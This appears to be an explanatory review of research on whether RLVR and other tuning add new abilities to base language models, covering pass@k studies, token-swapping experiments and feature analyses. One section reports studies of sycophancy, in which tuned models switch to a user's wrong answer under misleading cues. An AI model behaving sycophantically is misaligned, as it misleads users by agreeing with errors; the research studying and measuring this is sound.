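No method can calculate the shortest program exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs from compressed training examples, small sets of added parameters, or prompts. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following with SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo 3. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than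 90,000 times as much.

In a comparison of checkpoints from before and after tuning, the pretrained models could reach high scores, but their best scores typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers' tuning, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. This supports a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which pretraining makes an ability available and tuning supplies much of the information needed to use it.

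The definition measures the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A 151-kilobyte program might take an afternoon to find or be practically impossible to find. For a developer choosing a base model, the difficulty of finding the program matters more than its length.

### Sampling the base model hundreds of times

In 2025, researchers began to test directly whether base models could already solve the problems that RLVR seemed to teach them to solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used base versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. For programming and problems involving images, they started from models that had already had some tuning.

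The RLVR models did better with one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 points. The base models caught up as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds, and then moved ahead. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32B base model led its RLVR-trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at large k because it may raise the model's success rate on some problems at the expense of others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of attempts, and RLVR raises its success rate to 90 percent on one and lowers it to 0.05 percent on the other. The average pass@1 rises from 5 to 45 percent, while the average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 56 percent.

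With hundreds of attempts, a model could guess the final number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning. Guessing is an even less likely explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

Two other findings supported their conclusion that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve. The base model gave the trained model's solutions about as high a probability as its own more likely ones, though they checked this on only two problems. And a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its base at every k, so a stronger teacher could apparently supply reasoning that RLVR did not.

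Some of the base models' success may have come from memorization. Most of the models were versions of Qwen2.5, whose pretraining data probably included MATH-500, and hundreds of attempts give a model more chances to reproduce a memorized answer. But Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, so memorization probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Why many attempts can hide progress

A fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most RLVR training goes to problems where this score can barely rise. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5 percent, and 256 attempts would all fail only about once in 10¹⁵ cases. More training on that problem can't noticeably improve its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers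 less varied and cause it to lose rare solutions.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through its problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the team updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

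The last result matters most because it suggests that the narrowing comes from how people usually train and isn't inevitable. But it doesn't show that the newly solved problems were out of the base model's reach, because a model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average will still fail all of 256 attempts about 43 percent of the time.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a similar account, in which training helps when the model's most common answer is correct but can eliminate a correct answer that is less common. The paper recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved but the trained model did not, which an average score hides.

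### Longer training and help from a teacher

*ProRL* (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion than the pass@k study, that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning applied directly to a much larger base model, with a trillion parameters, 63 billion active per token. After the first stage of training, the model's pass@1 on the AIME 2026 problems was 84.2 percent. The developers then fine-tuned the base model on shortened versions of the trained model's correct solutions, and a second stage of reinforcement learning raised the score to 92.5 percent. Longer training clearly helped, but these scores can't settle whether *ProRL* is right, because accuracy on single attempts doesn't show whether the model could solve more problems than before or had only become more reliable.

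*Ring-Zero* also gives a rare comparison of two large base models from one family under the same training method. After the first stage, a model with 104 billion parameters solved 65.3 percent of the AIME 2026 problems, about 19 points below the trillion-parameter model. The published scores don't clearly support the paper's claim that the gap is wider on harder tests. The larger model led by 18 points on AIME 2024 and by 16 on the February 2026 HMMT, another competition. Of the tests reported for both models, HMMT was the one where each scored lowest.

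A small number of worked solutions from a teacher can extend the range of problems a model solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find problems the model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. They chose 20 of these, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the process three times, measuring again each time what the model could solve.

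Across five starting models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary RLVR. Four of the five had already gone through instruction or reasoning training, so they weren't strictly base models. The worked solutions also mean reinforcement learning didn't produce the gain alone. But 20 solutions per round is very little text, so the result is useful to developers, who may need only a few examples to get past the point where every sampled answer fails.

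### A few changed tokens

Comparing the text of base and tuned models shows that the necessary change can be small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, then used the base and trained models together to generate solutions. The trained model supplied the next token wherever the two models ranked different tokens as most likely, which was at about 4 percent of positions, and the base model supplied the rest. The table gives the percentage of 120 AIME problems solved per attempt.

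| How the solution was written | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, with the base model's favourite token wherever the models differ | 14.7 |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever they differ | 18.4 |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 |

Changing one token in 25 recovered about 90 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A single opening word, which the trained model almost always used, recovered 35 percent. Sharpening the base model, which means making its likely answers even more likely without telling it which are correct, gave no consistent benefit on AIME. "Sharpening" is therefore an incomplete description of RLVR, because the training also has to identify which choices lead to correct answers.

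The base model borrowed few tokens, but each one altered everything it wrote afterwards, and the combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 percent of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4 percent, so the base model's variety was still useful. The method is slow because it runs two models for every token, and it only works once the trained model exists.

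Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during GRPO using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. They applied the same autoencoder to every checkpoint so that each feature kept its meaning. Most of the change was in about ten features in late layers. The features that grew stronger were mainly about layout, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas.

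The team then strengthened these features in the original model without any training. Its score rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent under a grader that required the right answer in the right format, compared with 17.5 percent after reinforcement learning. The score changed much less when the grader ignored the format, so early training had mostly taught the model to format answers it could already work out.

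Longer training had a larger effect, with accuracy regardless of format rising from 30.0 to 40.8 percent after 2,000 further steps. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that the model solved only after reinforcement learning and sampled the original model 64 times on each. It solved all 29 at least once. These problems are fairly easy, so the result provides little evidence about harder ones.

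### Sycophancy in base and tuned models

Tuning can also strengthen unwanted tendencies. Gupta and colleagues found that most base models rarely switch to a wrong answer because of a misleading cue, while tuned ones often do. This switching includes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The researchers then looked inside the models to see whether the base versions already had the tendency but hidden.

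For each kind of cue, researchers averaged a tuned model's internal activity when it gave in to the cue and, separately, when it resisted. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of possible activity. They used AUROC to measure how well this direction separated new cases. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case of giving in scores higher than a randomly chosen case of resisting. Guessing gives 0.5, and the tuned models averaged 0.69 to 0.82.

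Base models rarely gave in to the misleading cue, so they supplied too few examples of their own. The researchers therefore gave them the same prompts and tested whether the base models' internal activity could predict which prompts the tuned model would get wrong. Because some questions are harder even without the cue, they subtracted the AUROC for versions that lacked it. The difference was only 0.01 to 0.09 in four of the five families, with Qwen2.5 again an exception.

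Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning made the direction three to five times stronger. That ratio is rough because it uses a different baseline for each group, a random direction for the tuned models and the same questions without cues for the base models. The weak direction in the base models was also quite different from the tuned one, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10, where 1 would mean the same direction. The base models' direction was clearest when the user openly suggested an answer and nearly absent for the other cues.

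In OLMo 2, most of the change came from SFT. Of the questions the model could answer without a cue, it gave in to the cue on 5.3 percent at the base checkpoint and 57.7 percent after SFT. The direction was almost as predictive at the SFT checkpoint as in the final model. This is only one model family, but it suggests that imitating helpful answers can make a model too willing to accept what the prompt implies, even before anyone rewards it for pleasing people.

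The direction also affects what the models do. Subtracting it from their activity corrected 7 to 20 percent of the errors caused by cues, compared with less than 5 percent for a random direction. So these measurements found only a fairly small part of the cause.

Some of the mechanism for sycophancy comes from pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. The ten strongest heads in later layers had almost the same effect in both versions. In earlier layers, the tuned model's ten strongest heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. That comparison exaggerates the difference because it picks the heads that were strongest after tuning. Across all early heads, the effect grew by about a third.

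Tuning may partly work by connecting things the base model already represents. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) extracted from the base versions of two model families a feature related to how a text addresses someone, then strengthened it in both the base and tuned versions. Sycophancy rose more in the tuned models. The feature existed before tuning but had less influence on whether the model agreed with the user.

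*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tested 56 open-weight models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on 13 kinds of manipulation. Instruction tuning could make small models easier to mislead but usually made large ones harder to mislead, mainly by increasing their preference for the true answer. Gupta and colleagues studied only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their result may not apply to larger assistants.

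### What counts as a new ability

Part of the dispute over RLVR is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how training can make long problems solvable by improving steps the model already knows. Suppose a solution has 200 steps and the base model gets each right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. It completes the solution about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 98 percent, the model succeeds about once in 57 attempts.

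Suppose a tuned model finds a solution that its base model would never produce, although no single step in it is new. Someone could say that training only sharpened existing skills, and someone else could fairly call the solution a new ability, but both would predict the same result from any experiment.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. They therefore judge a base model by what it can do in a realistic number, such as 128 or 1,024. By that standard, the 200-step solution would count as new. Limiting the number of attempts makes the definition more useful to developers, but the limit depends on what sampling costs and can be higher for a cheaper model.

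Facts differ from reasoning in this respect. A model that has never seen a particular ten-digit code has one chance in ten billion of guessing it, and practice with other codes doesn't help. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the complete code will therefore almost never have a correct answer to reward, much as the base model barrier implies. SFT can teach the code by including it in an example. So the hypothesis that tuning adds no knowledge is more plausible for RLVR than for tuning in general.

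The researchers do disagree about some facts. Yue and colleagues found that coverage shrank as training continued, and they take this as a sign that current RLVR stays within the base model's abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the loss to training too long on problems the model can already solve, and predict that choosing problems better will prevent it. Their experiment supports their view, but it used only one 7-billion-parameter model, which had been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics.

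It is also unclear how far reinforcement learning can go without a teacher. A good test would use problems written after the base model's training data was collected, and sample the base model perhaps a hundred thousand times on each. It would then train the model at length with only right-or-wrong rewards and check whether it solves any problems that the base model never did. Experiments so far fall well short of this. Yue and colleagues drew 2,048 samples for their hardest competition problems, and many of the studies used well-known tests.
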